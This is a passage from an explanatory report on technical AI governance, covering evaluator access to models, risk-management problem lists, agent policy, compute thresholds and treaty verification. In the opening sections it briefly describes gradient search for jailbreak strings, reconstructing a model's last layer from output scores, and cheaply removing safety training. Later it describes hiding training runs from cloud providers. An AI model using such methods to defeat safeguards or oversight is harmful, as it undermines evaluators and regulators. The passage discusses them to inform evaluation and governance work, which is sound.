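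Two capacities conflict most clearly over third-party access to models. An outside evaluator may want anything from ordinary use of a chatbot to full control over its weights, and the right level of access depends on the test.

With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs and read outputs. This is enough to check how a model answers a fixed set of questions, but it's much less efficient for finding rare failures. Suppose an evaluator wants a string of 20 words that makes a model ignore its safety training, and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 words. There are two million ways to change a single word (20 × 100,000), and with black-box access the evaluator has to try them one by one. With white-box access to the weights, the evaluator can calculate a gradient that estimates the effect of all two million changes at once. The estimates are rough, but they show which changes to try first.

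Evaluators need permission to train the model further for some tests. A model may refuse to help with a cyberattack because its developer trained it to refuse, even though it still has the skill to help. Further training can show how much effort it would take to remove the refusals. An evaluator without this access might report that the model is safe when a little more training would make it dangerous.

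Developers have good reasons to limit access, because a stolen copy of the weights is a stolen copy of the product, and a thief could also remove its safeguards. Even limited access can reveal something. To choose its next word, a language model multiplies a list of internal numbers, h, by a table of weights, W, which gives a score for every word in the vocabulary:

scores = W · h

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 words and h has 8,000 numbers. Every possible list of scores lies in a space of at most 8,000 dimensions. An evaluator who collects slightly more than 8,000 complete and precise lists can work out the length of h, which developers often keep secret, and reconstruct W up to a change of coordinates. The evaluator therefore learns something about the weights without seeing them, but couldn't rebuild the whole system, because W is only the model's last layer.

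A developer can prevent this by returning only the few highest scores or by adding noise, but these restrictions make some tests less accurate. For example, an evaluator measuring how likely a model is to give a rare but dangerous answer may need the low scores that the developer has hidden. With this software setting, the developer has to give up some security to give evaluators more access.

Other arrangements can reduce the conflict. The evaluator could work in a secure room at the company, which is possible today, though the company controls access to the room and can see what the evaluator is doing. The evaluator could also send test code to run beside the model and receive only the results. Bucknall points to current work on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people compute on data without seeing all of it. Some of these compute on encrypted data, which protects both the developer's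 weights and the evaluator's secret questions but makes a large model much slower and more expensive to run.

Bucknall also notes that third parties need some way to confirm that they are testing the model they think they are, and that results can differ between versions of a model or between hardware and software setups. If a company quietly updates its model during an audit, a second team can't repeat the first team's test. Keeping old versions available would fix this, but running them costs money and keeps their known flaws in circulation.

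The European Commission will have to decide these details whenever it uses its power to evaluate models. A legal right to evaluate is of little use if the company can choose a form of access that hides the problem. The survey doesn't settle how much access the Commission should demand, but it does separate what the test needs, what the developer risks, and how either side can check the other.

### What the survey leaves to others

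Reuel and colleagues reject techno-solutionism, the belief that technical tools can solve social or political problems by themselves. They describe technical work as "merely one component of a comprehensive AI governance portfolio" and say it should serve political and other solutions. This is a sensible warning, but a catalogue for engineers will still be biased toward problems that engineers can state and work on.

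In the Illinois audits, for example, several entries in the grid would help an auditor examine a model, but a legislature has to decide who chooses and pays the auditor. Bucknall lists independence, access, information and expertise among the things that outside oversight needs. Technical tools help most with access and information. An auditor who fears losing the contract may use a better test to write a more detailed report but still leave out unfavorable findings.

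Reuel and colleagues leave out work that directly makes AI systems safer. Their neutrality about policies helps people with different politics use the same list, but it also means that a researcher can solve a problem on it and make things worse. They acknowledge that some tools can be used for harm as well as good. For example, an abuser can use a filter made for curators to find abuse material. Records of how people use a chatbot could help researchers measure its effects, but they could also help a government see which citizens ask about protests.

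The survey's neutrality is reasonable in a catalogue, but anyone choosing a project from it also has to ask who would hold the finished tool and what would stop them from misusing it. Some entries also conflict with each other. A funder who pays separately for the best access project and the best security project may get two systems that can't be used together, and might do better to pay one team to work on both.

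### Extensions since 2024

In a May 2025 talk, Bucknall adds another way to use the grid. He starts with a problem policymakers have, a lack of information about AI, and asks which cells would help. He shows figures from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Stanford researchers score how much developers disclose. The average score was 89% for capabilities, 47% for risks, 31% for measures to reduce risks and 15% for impacts.

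The score for impacts may be low because companies don't disclose what they know about how their systems affect people, or because they don't know. Bucknall suggests that lack of knowledge is at least part of the reason, because nobody has a good way to measure impacts. A disclosure law would help if companies were withholding information, but if they don't have it, the law would mostly produce empty or speculative reports until somebody developed better measurements.

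He applies the same approach to incidents. Many existing databases include only publicly reported incidents, so they miss an unknown number of others. A confidential system could catch more of them, but its designers would have to decide which facts to collect, how to obtain them and how to protect private information. As Virkkunen's remarks suggest, companies don't always notice what their agents do, and they can't report what they have missed, even confidentially, so monitoring inside the company has to come first. Starting from the policymaker's difficulty puts the problems in an order, which the grid alone doesn't do.

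Casper, a co-author of the survey, also led *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), which presents 16 technical challenges for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The challenges cover training data, training algorithms, evaluations, deployment and ecosystem monitoring, so they overlap with the survey's headings but focus on open-weight models.

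This narrower focus changes some of the problems considerably. Outside evaluators can inspect the weights or train the model further without the developer's permission, which removes much of the difficulty over access to models. Theft of the weights no longer matters either. But the developer can't withdraw a model after people have copied it, and can't monitor how they use it, so safeguards that survive modification become more important.

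Open weights also don't reveal to an evaluator which data the developer trained the model on, or which tests it failed before release. Casper describes the field as nascent and argues that a rigorous science of managing these risks will need openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights. For someone investigating harmful training data, as in the LAION-5B case, a published dataset may be more useful than a published model.

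## Lists addressed to named actors: frontier risk management and AI agents

Reuel and colleagues help a cryptographer find a suitable problem, but they don't say who should solve it. Two other lists are more specific about who should use or answer their questions. One covers how developers manage the risks of frontier AI and names responsible groups for each of its 39 problems. The other covers AI agents and is meant mainly for policymakers.

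### Five stages of managing a risk

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that engineers in aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long had standards for managing risk, but the standards for AI mostly predate general-purpose models. AI companies have developed safety practices that don't fully fit the older standards and may undermine them. A research group at Oxford published the list in February 2026, and a preprint followed in April.

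Its five stages follow ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk in any organisation. The table applies them to a developer who worries that criminals will use a new model for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

| Stage | What the developer does | Problems | One of the questions, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Decides which uses to consider, what the process should achieve and how much harm is too much | 10 | Where does a system end if other companies modify it and build it into their products? |
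| Identification | Lists how criminals could use the model and which safeguards exist | 5 | How can a developer foresee events that have no precedent? |
| Analysis | Estimates how many attacks would succeed and what they would cost | 11 | How can outsiders get enough access for a serious test without putting secrets at risk? |
| Evaluation | Compares the estimate with the limit and decides on release | 4 | How should a developer combine risks that it can't measure in the same way? |
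| Mitigation | Reduces the risk, then estimates it again | 9 | Will a dangerous skill stay gone after a developer removes it? |

The developer repeats the last three stages until the risk is acceptable. It should set the limit first, because a developer who has already seen the estimate can pick a limit that the model meets.

ISO 31000 defines risk as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which would include a lawsuit or a lost customer. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the definition in a safety guide, ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers only the probability and severity of harm. Under this definition, a developer that buys insurance against ransomware claims hasn't mitigated the risk, because the attacks do as much harm as before.

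As with the 2025 survey, the counts don't measure importance. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a topic may have few entries because nobody understands it well enough to say what is wrong. They leave out security, and activities that run through every stage, such as reporting and review.

### A "who" and a "type"

Under each question Ziosi and colleagues write a line headed "who", with the groups best placed to work on it, and a line headed "type", which says what kind of problem it is. They use three types:

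- Eight problems reflect a lack of scientific or technical consensus. For example, researchers disagree about whether machine unlearning removes a harmful capability or only hides it until somebody retrains the model.
- Eighteen problems reflect a conflict with traditional risk management. One concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Engineers designed them for mature technologies with well-known hazards, and AI has few of those.
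- Twelve problems are shortcomings in implementation, where people broadly agree on what to do but don't do it well. Companies publish documents about their models, for instance, but often leave the sections on limitations and evaluation empty.

One problem, about foreseeing harms that appear only after other companies build on a model, has no type.

The types are useful because they call for different responses. A lack of consensus is a reason to fund research. A conflict with older methods requires adapting either the standard or the practice, and a failure of implementation probably needs staff, money or enforcement. If the classification is right, nearly a third of the list doesn't mainly need new science. But some of the labels are doubtful. Ziosi and colleagues classify the problem of comparing risks across companies as one of implementation, but they also report that the companies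 have no shared baseline, which looks more like a lack of consensus.

### Objectives that conflict and change

One planning problem is how to specify a coherent set of objectives when they conflict and may change as a system's capabilities and the company's goals develop. This is easier in older industries such as aviation, where a designer can adopt the goal that no single failure shall cause loss of life and keep it from the initial design until the aircraft is retired.

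Suppose a developer wants a coding model to obey the law, help customers find flaws in their own software, and give no meaningful help to criminals. These objectives are compatible while the model finds only the flaws that any scanning tool would find. But if a new version finds flaws that nobody knew about, the skill that helps a hospital repair its systems also helps someone break into them, and the developer's original objectives aren't ranked by priority. The developer could limit the skill to vetted security teams, but small organisations without such a team would get no help.

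Ranking the objectives in advance would settle some of these conflicts. Ziosi and colleagues point out that some objectives are legally binding and others only aspirational, which gives a partial ranking. This ranking doesn't help much here, because the law may allow both wide and narrow access. They also cite a suggestion that companies adopt first principles so they don't have to improvise after every advance.

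A related problem is when to revise the objectives. Under the standards, organisations set objectives at the start but should keep refining them. A developer should base its objectives on the risks it finds, but those objectives also determine which risks it looks for. A company that never aimed to avoid helping criminals may never test for that risk, and so won't discover that it should have had that aim. Something outside the process, such as an incident report or a regulator's question, may have to prompt the revision.

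Flexible objectives can also be abused. A company might relax an objective because circumstances have changed or because its model failed to meet it, and outsiders can't easily tell which unless the company publishes each version with a date and a reason. Ziosi and colleagues don't propose this or any other remedy, since they think the people involved are better placed to find one. For both problems, they name developers' safety and policy teams and researchers who study management and governance in other fields.

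### How much risk is too much

The planning stage also includes criteria for accepting a risk, and other industries express theirs as numbers. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. At that limit, a type of aircraft that flies 50 million hours in total would have an expected 0.05 such failures. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

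AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. When a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company adds safeguards or holds back the release. But the risk also depends on who gets the model and what they try to do with it. Many companies therefore look at marginal risk, which is how much a model changes the risk relative to a baseline, and they choose different baselines.

With invented numbers, the ransomware case shows how much this choice matters. Without AI, criminals attempt 100 attacks a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000:

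100 × 0.05 × $50,000 = $250,000

With the new model they attempt 200 attacks and 10% succeed:

200 × 0.10 × $50,000 = $1,000,000

Compared with a world without AI, the new model adds $750,000 of harm a year. But if a rival's model is already on the market and total harm is already $950,000, the new model adds only $50,000, or about 5%. If every developer may exceed the harm from the best existing model by 5%, total harm doubles after 15 releases (1.05^15 ≈ 2.1), even though each developer passed its own test. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

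For the question of how to tie acceptance criteria to harm, the list names developers, standards bodies, researchers and affected members of the public, but surprisingly not regulators. Yet the paper notes in a footnote that in aviation the regulator, not the individual company, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Regulators appear only at the evaluation stage, for the question of how to make companies apply their criteria more consistently.

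### Questions for policymakers about AI agents

Partnership on AI's *Preparing for AI Agent Governance*, by Jacob Pratt and Thalia Khan, appeared in September 2025. The Partnership is a non-profit that large technology companies founded in 2016, and its partners now include universities and advocacy groups. Pratt and Khan (2025) arrange 12 main questions and 45 sub-questions under three requirements for governing a technology:

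- Foundational understanding. How do agents differ from existing AI systems? Which laws already apply to them, and how are different jurisdictions responding?
- Impact assessment. How will people use agents and get access to them? How large might the benefits and risks be? Where will the market correct problems without help?
- Intervention evaluation. How might policymakers run regulatory sandboxes, monitor agents after release, build supporting infrastructure, use licences and audits, or encourage beneficial adoption?

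A legislator can use the question about markets to decide where to start. If an AI travel agent books the wrong flights, its customers suffer and will probably switch to a competitor. If it reserves tables at five restaurants and cancels four at the last minute, the customer is happy but the restaurants lose business. Competition between agents won't fix that second problem and could make it worse.

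Several proposals address the infrastructure question. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that law has to build systems for making and applying rules as well as write the rules. One of her examples is a regime for registering and identifying autonomous agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo that followed a 2026 workshop, also recommends standardised agent IDs. Like a number plate, an ID could connect an agent's actions to a person who must answer for them. This would help the restaurants in the example but would do much less against a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, because an agent that gets in through a software flaw bypasses any ID check.

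Partnership on AI recommends that policymakers gather evidence before they write prescriptive rules. It favours sandboxes, in which companies try out new systems under a regulator's supervision, and testbeds. This is reasonable when nobody knows how people will use a technology, though it also benefits companies that want to delay regulation. The approach depends on policymakers having enough time. In 2025 the Partnership thought they had a chance to prepare because poor reliability and security had "stifled" the adoption of agents.

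That chance may have been brief. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) cite figures from the consultancy KPMG in which the share of organisations deploying agents rose from 11% to 42% between the first and third quarters of 2025. KPMG sells advice on AI, and a deployment may be small, so the figures don't show that agents were doing much of any organisation's work, but they do suggest that adoption wasn't being stifled.

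The evidence was also thin. Raji and Bashir searched for research published between 2020 and 2025 on governing AI agents and kept 21 peer-reviewed papers, only one of which they label empirical. They left out 33 papers and reports that lacked peer review, a serious omission in such a fast-moving field. Still, a legislator who wanted data on how organisations govern agents would have found very little.

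### Who has accepted an assignment

Research lists have good reason to name an addressee. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* advises policymakers that an intervention is likely to work better the more precisely they identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. Researchers who name an actor in a list can only ask it to act, because they lack a legislature's power to impose a duty.

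No developer, regulator or standards body seems to have publicly accepted a problem from the risk management list. The main visible reaction is a blog post by the software vendor Airia, *What Rigorous AI Risk Management Actually Requires*, which recommends the list to business customers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Frontier AI Governance* describes the online version as an experiment, and it may be too early to expect more. But the assignments are also easy to ignore, because each problem is addressed to at least two groups, and the groups are categories such as "regulators" rather than particular offices. Developers are among the addressees of 37 of the 39 problems, but the paper lists no frontier AI developer among its affiliations.

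Those who have followed up on the questions are largely the people who wrote them. The memo *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) examines the requirement in the EU's code of practice that signatories meet the "state of the art" in safety and security. Ten of the memo's 17 writers had also worked on the risk management list. The Future Society (2026), a policy institute that also published the memo, says that neither the code nor the AI Act explains what makes a practice state of the art or who should be involved in advancing it. If the Commission adopted an answer, an open problem would become part of a legal duty, which would assign responsibility much more strongly than a "who" line does.

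Partnership on AI has also taken up its own agenda. It published companion papers on detecting agents' failures in real time and on global governance, and its 2026 priorities begin with infrastructure for governing agents. *AI Agent Governance*, from the think tank IAPS, offers one explanation for why so few groups are involved. It found only a few researchers working on these problems, mostly in civil society, public research institutes and the frontier companies.

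Governments have started to work on the same subjects, though there is no visible sign that either list prompted them. Singapore issued a governance framework for agents in January 2026, the only formal one that Raji and Bashir could find. In August, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an analytical framework for agents that work across organisations. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) names people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and the EU AI Office, so some of the addressees take part in joint documents, but taking part does not commit them to solving a particular problem by a particular date.

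### Asking companies about their own incentives

In answering some of the questions, developers would help design the pressures that act on them. One such question is how to create incentives for thorough monitoring after a model's release, now that most monitoring is voluntary. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $1 million in repairs and lost business. If the company hides it, it has a 10% chance of being caught and penalized $5 million. The expected cost of hiding it is $500,000, so a company that cares only about money stays silent. Reporting becomes cheaper if the chance of discovery rises above 20% or the penalty rises above $10 million.

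The company can't credibly set either number for itself. It can supply facts nobody else has, such as what it records and what better monitoring would cost, but an authority has to set the penalty and look for hidden incidents. The same division of labour would suit the problem of conflicting objectives, since developers know which conflicts come up in practice but somebody else should have a say in how much danger the public accepts.

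Ziosi and colleagues recognise this in one case. Their question about how to make outside assessment independent is one of only two not addressed to developers. The other is about companies that game legal classifications. They cite research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. The proposed remedies include pooled funding, a legal right to publish critical findings, and having a regulator assign auditors to companies in rotation from a list. Each takes a decision away from the company, so it makes sense to address the question to regulators, assessors and researchers. Developers are still listed first for deciding how much risk is acceptable, which makes less sense.

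## Compute governance: what researchers still need to measure

Compute thresholds are appealing partly because developers have less room to argue about how many operations they used to train a model than about how much risk is acceptable. But the count is less objective than it looks, and developers increasingly improve their models in ways that a simple count misses.

### Four properties of compute

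Sastry, Heim and colleagues make the main case for governing AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Several of the 19 authors worked at OpenAI or GovAI. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable AI models had doubled about every six months since 2010, because developers reliably got better models by using more of it. They also argue that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent, because it can be detected and quantified, people can be denied access to it, and its supply chain is concentrated.

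A large training run is hard to hide because it needs so much power and space. Amazon's cloud division announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the buildings for such clusters can cover several football fields. But someone could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite images don't show what the chips are doing.

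Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Algorithms are much harder to withhold, as the US government found when it failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Buyers can still get around a chip ban by smuggling chips, renting them through the cloud or using types the ban doesn't cover. Restricting chips also works less well after a model is trained, since a thief may need only a few dozen to run a copy of a stolen model.

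Inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, which is much easier than measuring a research team's talent. But Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that methods for measuring training compute weren't fully standardised, and that compute is only a rough guide to capability. For example, AlphaFold 2 predicts protein shapes better than people can, but training it took fewer than 10^23 operations, roughly a hundredth of what GPT-4 took.

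One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. This concentration gives governments a few places to intervene. But blocking a country from buying chips may weaken that leverage, because it gives the country a stronger reason to build its own supply chain.

Sastry and colleagues also warn that compute governance could expose trade secrets, invade privacy and concentrate power in whoever controls access. Their main safeguard is to keep the rules narrow. They estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022, so a rule limited to those chips could leave almost all computing unaffected. They would use compute controls only for harms that must be prevented, such as those too large for anyone to compensate, and would review thresholds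 at least once a year.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given capability, while the most capable models keep using more. Under a fixed compute threshold, the law covers more and more models, including some that are no longer near the frontier, and models below the threshold may develop dangerous capabilities. Even yearly reviews don't resolve this, because raising the threshold would solve the first problem but make the second worse.

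### Counting one training run

Take a language model with 405 billion parameters, or weights, the same size as Meta's Llama 3 405B. Suppose the developer trains the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computers perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. With P parameters and D tokens, the total is:

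C ≈ 6 × P × D = 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The Austrian regulator RTR gives the same estimate for Llama 3 405B, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

Hardware records provide a check. Let N be the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the average share of that speed that the chips achieve:

C = N × L × H × U

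An H100 has a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 operations per second. At 40% utilization, 16,000 of them perform about 6.3 × 10^18 operations per second, so the run should take about 69 days. If the developer's records show a much shorter run, at least one of the figures is wrong.

Utilization is the hardest of these numbers for an outsider to know. Over the same 69 days, assuming 30% utilization gives 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while assuming 50% gives 4.7 × 10^25. The outsider also has to know the number format, because an H100 can work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on the 16-bit numbers used for the 989 figure.

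The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models. Providers may use any method if, in their best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30%. They must count all operations equally, whatever the number format, and document their assumptions.

The example model used 3.8 times the EU compute threshold of 10^25 but 38% of the 10^26 threshold in California, New York and Illinois. The 30% margin does not change which thresholds it exceeds. The margin does matter for a developer that reports 8 × 10^24, because the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold.

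New York's additional condition, that the compute cost more than $100 million, may also matter more over time. Sastry and colleagues put the price of renting an H100 at about $5.60 an hour. At that price and 30% utilization, 10^26 operations would cost about $520 million, so the condition would exempt no models. They also report that the number of operations per dollar doubles every two to two and a half years. On that trend, the cost would fall below $100 million around 2029, and New York would start to exempt some models that California covers.

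The Commission uses a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. It raised this figure tenfold between its draft and final guidelines, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The research group Epoch AI identified at least 201 models that exceed the new figure and another 126 that might exceed it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

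The Commission's examples show why lawmakers count operations rather than parameters. Training a model with 600 million parameters on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP it took to train a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens.

### What belongs in the total

Most developers do more than a single training run. To decide whether a model crosses the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission wants them to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to its capabilities. It then makes exceptions:

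| Use of compute | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Training and fine-tuning the model | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the larger "parent" model used in distillation | No |
| Training a separate model to score outputs | No |
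| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something | No |

Synthetic data is material that an AI system generates for training. In an earlier example, generating it raised a developer's total from 8 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the Commission's rule, that model crosses the threshold if the data is private but not if it is public, because public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. This makes sense for data that a developer finds online, but a developer just above the threshold could apparently drop below it by publishing its own synthetic data.

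Reinforcement learning makes the simple formula, 6 × P × D, much less accurate. The developer has the model attempt a task many times, scores the attempts and adjusts the model to make successful ones more likely. The Commission gives a similar example for synthetic data, in which a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, but the compute used to generate all 100 counts. If the model generates its own samples, each token takes about 2P operations to generate and another 6P to train on. A developer who keeps one token in ten therefore uses about 26P operations per token kept, and the formula includes only 6P of them, or 23%.

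The guidelines exclude the compute for training a reward model, which scores the attempts, but don't cover the compute for running it. Under the general rule, this compute should probably count, since the scores help improve the model being trained.

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose the 405-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens and the developer uses them to train a model with 20 billion parameters:

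Generating the data: 2 × (405 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP

Training the smaller model: 6 × (20 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Even if the data stays private, so that the compute used to generate it counts, the total is 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold. The 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the larger model doesn't count, although much of the smaller model's ability presumably comes from that training. Somebody would have to test the smaller model to find out whether any dangerous skills carried over.

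The Commission treats a company that fine-tunes another company's model as the provider of a new model if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a company that can't estimate the original figure should set the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model. For the example model, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would require fine-tuning on more than five trillion tokens.

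*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports cases of institutions materially changing a model's capabilities with modest datasets and far less than a third of the compute used to train the original. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one chip. The one-third rule may be a reasonable way to identify who has built something close to a new model, but it won't identify people who have made an existing model more dangerous.

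Training totals also leave out the compute used to run a model. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as letting a model use more compute to generate intermediate steps before it answers. A 1,000-token answer from the example model takes about 8 × 10^14 operations. If the model first generates a million tokens of intermediate steps, it uses about a thousand times as many operations and may solve a problem that it would otherwise get wrong, but its training total stays the same.

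Legislators could also count the compute used to run a model, but they would have to choose what to add up. Counting the total across all users would single out popular models, including weak ones. Counting the compute per answer would track capability more closely, but customers can often change that amount after the developer has classified the model.

A review of the EU threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission hadn't committed to doing so.

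*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act kept the original timetable for the rules on general-purpose models. The 10^25 FLOP threshold appears to be unchanged. If frontier compute is still doubling every six months, raising the threshold tenfold would offset only about 20 months of growth.

### Which chips a rule should cover

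The five compute questions in the 2025 survey by Reuel and colleagues are about hardware and what people run on it. Question 13 is which chip specifications best indicate that a chip is suitable for AI, and how AI differs from other uses of powerful chips. Regulators need to know this to restrict the relevant chips without also restricting chips used for weather forecasting or games.

In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia's A800 had the same processing speed as the restricted A100, but it complied with the rule because it exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. Reuel and colleagues note that the A800 could still do complex AI work and was a top seller in China until the United States updated its controls a year later.

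How much a slower connection between chips slows training depends on the workload. Suppose each training step needs 10 seconds of calculation and 6 seconds of data exchange, and the chips can do both at once, so the step takes 10 seconds. Reducing the connection from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second lengthens the exchange to 9 seconds, but the step still takes 10. If the exchange had originally taken 9 seconds, it would now take 13.5, and each step would take 35% longer. A regulator can't tell which case applies from the chip's specifications alone, because the exchange time also depends on the software, which developers can rewrite to exchange less data.

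A limit on the speed of each chip has a different weakness, since a buyer can connect more of the slower chips. Reuel and colleagues call this "slicing" and list its effect on cost and efficiency as an open problem. The same uncertainty affects proposals to build networking limits into chips, and Sastry and colleagues leave the right limit to further research.

The techniques that Bengio and colleagues describe make question 13 harder. The speed at which a model generates text often depends more on how fast the chip can read the model from memory than on how fast it can calculate. A chip that seems poorly suited to initial training may therefore be very useful for reinforcement learning or for generating long chains of intermediate steps, and a rule based mainly on calculation speed could miss it.

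### Training in several places at once

Questions 14 and 15 ask how efficiently developers can train a model on many small clusters, and how others could detect this. The developer's main obstacle is communication between clusters. In the simplest arrangement, every cluster has a copy of the model and works on different data, and the clusters combine their adjustments after each step. For 405 billion parameters at two bytes each, one set of adjustments is 810 gigabytes, which takes about 65 seconds to send over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. If each step's calculation takes only 10 seconds, the chips spend most of their time waiting.

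The clusters could instead combine their adjustments once every 500 steps. They would then spend 65 seconds sending data for every 5,000 seconds of calculation, a delay of only 1.3%. But the copies of the model diverge between updates, which may make the finished model worse or require more training. Whether decentralized training is a serious way to avoid the rules depends largely on how big these effects are for the largest models.

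Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, required companies to report any cluster in a single data centre capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. A company with 10,000 H100s in each of ten data centres would not have had to report any of them. At 40% utilization, those chips could perform 10^26 operations in 29 days if splitting the work between sites caused no slowdown. The order's separate reporting rule for training runs would still have applied, but the government would have relied more on the company to declare the run.

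In 2024 Sastry and colleagues considered it technically infeasible to train large models on huge numbers of scattered gaming chips. A company with several medium-sized data centres is the more realistic concern. Reinforcement learning may suit such a company, because separate clusters can generate attempts at tasks independently and need only occasional model updates.

An outsider might recognise a split run because its clusters exchange similar amounts of data at regular intervals. This signal weakens as the developer finds ways to exchange data less often, so progress on question 14 could make question 15 harder to answer.

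### Telling what a data centre is running

Questions 16 and 17 ask whether a cloud provider could detect large training runs, and distinguish training from everyday use of AI models and from work unrelated to AI, without exposing its customers' secrets. Providers already collect a good deal of high-level data. Reuel and colleagues ask whether patterns in processor use would be enough to classify the work.

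Billing records can rule out many customers before anyone examines what they run. Even at peak speed, an H100 using 16-bit numbers would need 2.8 million chip-hours to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for a month uses 720,000 chip-hours, so that rental can't have crossed the threshold. If the customer might be using 8-bit numbers, the cut-off drops to about 1.4 million chip-hours.

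Above the cut-off, the provider has to look for patterns in how the chips are used. Initial training tends to keep thousands of chips steadily busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. A chatbot's workload usually rises and falls as its users wake and sleep. Scientific simulations often use more precise numbers than AI does.

A customer who wants to avoid classification can change these patterns. Reuel and colleagues mention adding noise to how the chips work, or splitting a job across accounts, providers or clusters. At 40% utilization, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours. If the developer splits them equally across three providers, each sees about 2.3 million and could correctly conclude that its share was too small to cross the threshold with 16-bit numbers.

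The providers could detect this by pooling their records, but that would mean sharing commercially sensitive customer information with competitors. Sastry and colleagues hope that new hardware and software could let a regulator learn only whether a customer complied, perhaps as a single yes or no, but they don't claim that this is ready to use. It would work only if the system could detect when several accounts belonged to the same developer.

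Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from ordinary use, even when nobody is trying to hide it. In the example with ten generated tokens for each one kept, 77% of the operations go into generating text, as a chatbot does for its customers. A classifier trained to recognise initial training could label most of this run as ordinary use. Reuel and colleagues warn that classifiers will have to keep up with changes in hardware, software and algorithms, so a good score on last year's workloads isn't enough. A convincing test would include recent training methods and some runs that a separate team had been paid to disguise.

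## Verifying international AI agreements: the lists of unsolved problems

A government that suspects a rival state of splitting a training run across three cloud providers can't order them to hand over their records, the way a regulator could if it suspected a domestic company. It has to rely on what it can observe from outside and what the rival agrees to show. The rival will want to show very little, since the computers may hold valuable model weights or do work for its intelligence services.

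In this literature, the prover is the party that declares what its computers did, and the verifier is the party that checks the declaration. Under a treaty between the United States and China, each state would play both roles. The prover has to show, without revealing its models, data or code, that it followed the rules. A state can show that it ran a required safety test by producing the results, but to show that it ran no forbidden training, it has to account for every large group of AI chips it owns.

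### Four lists of methods

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, want to detect two violations, unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres. They sort ten methods by whose cooperation the verifier needs:

- **National technical means**, which need no permission from the suspected state: satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.
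- **Access-dependent methods**, which need the suspected state to let inspectors in: visits to data centres, chip factories and AI developers.
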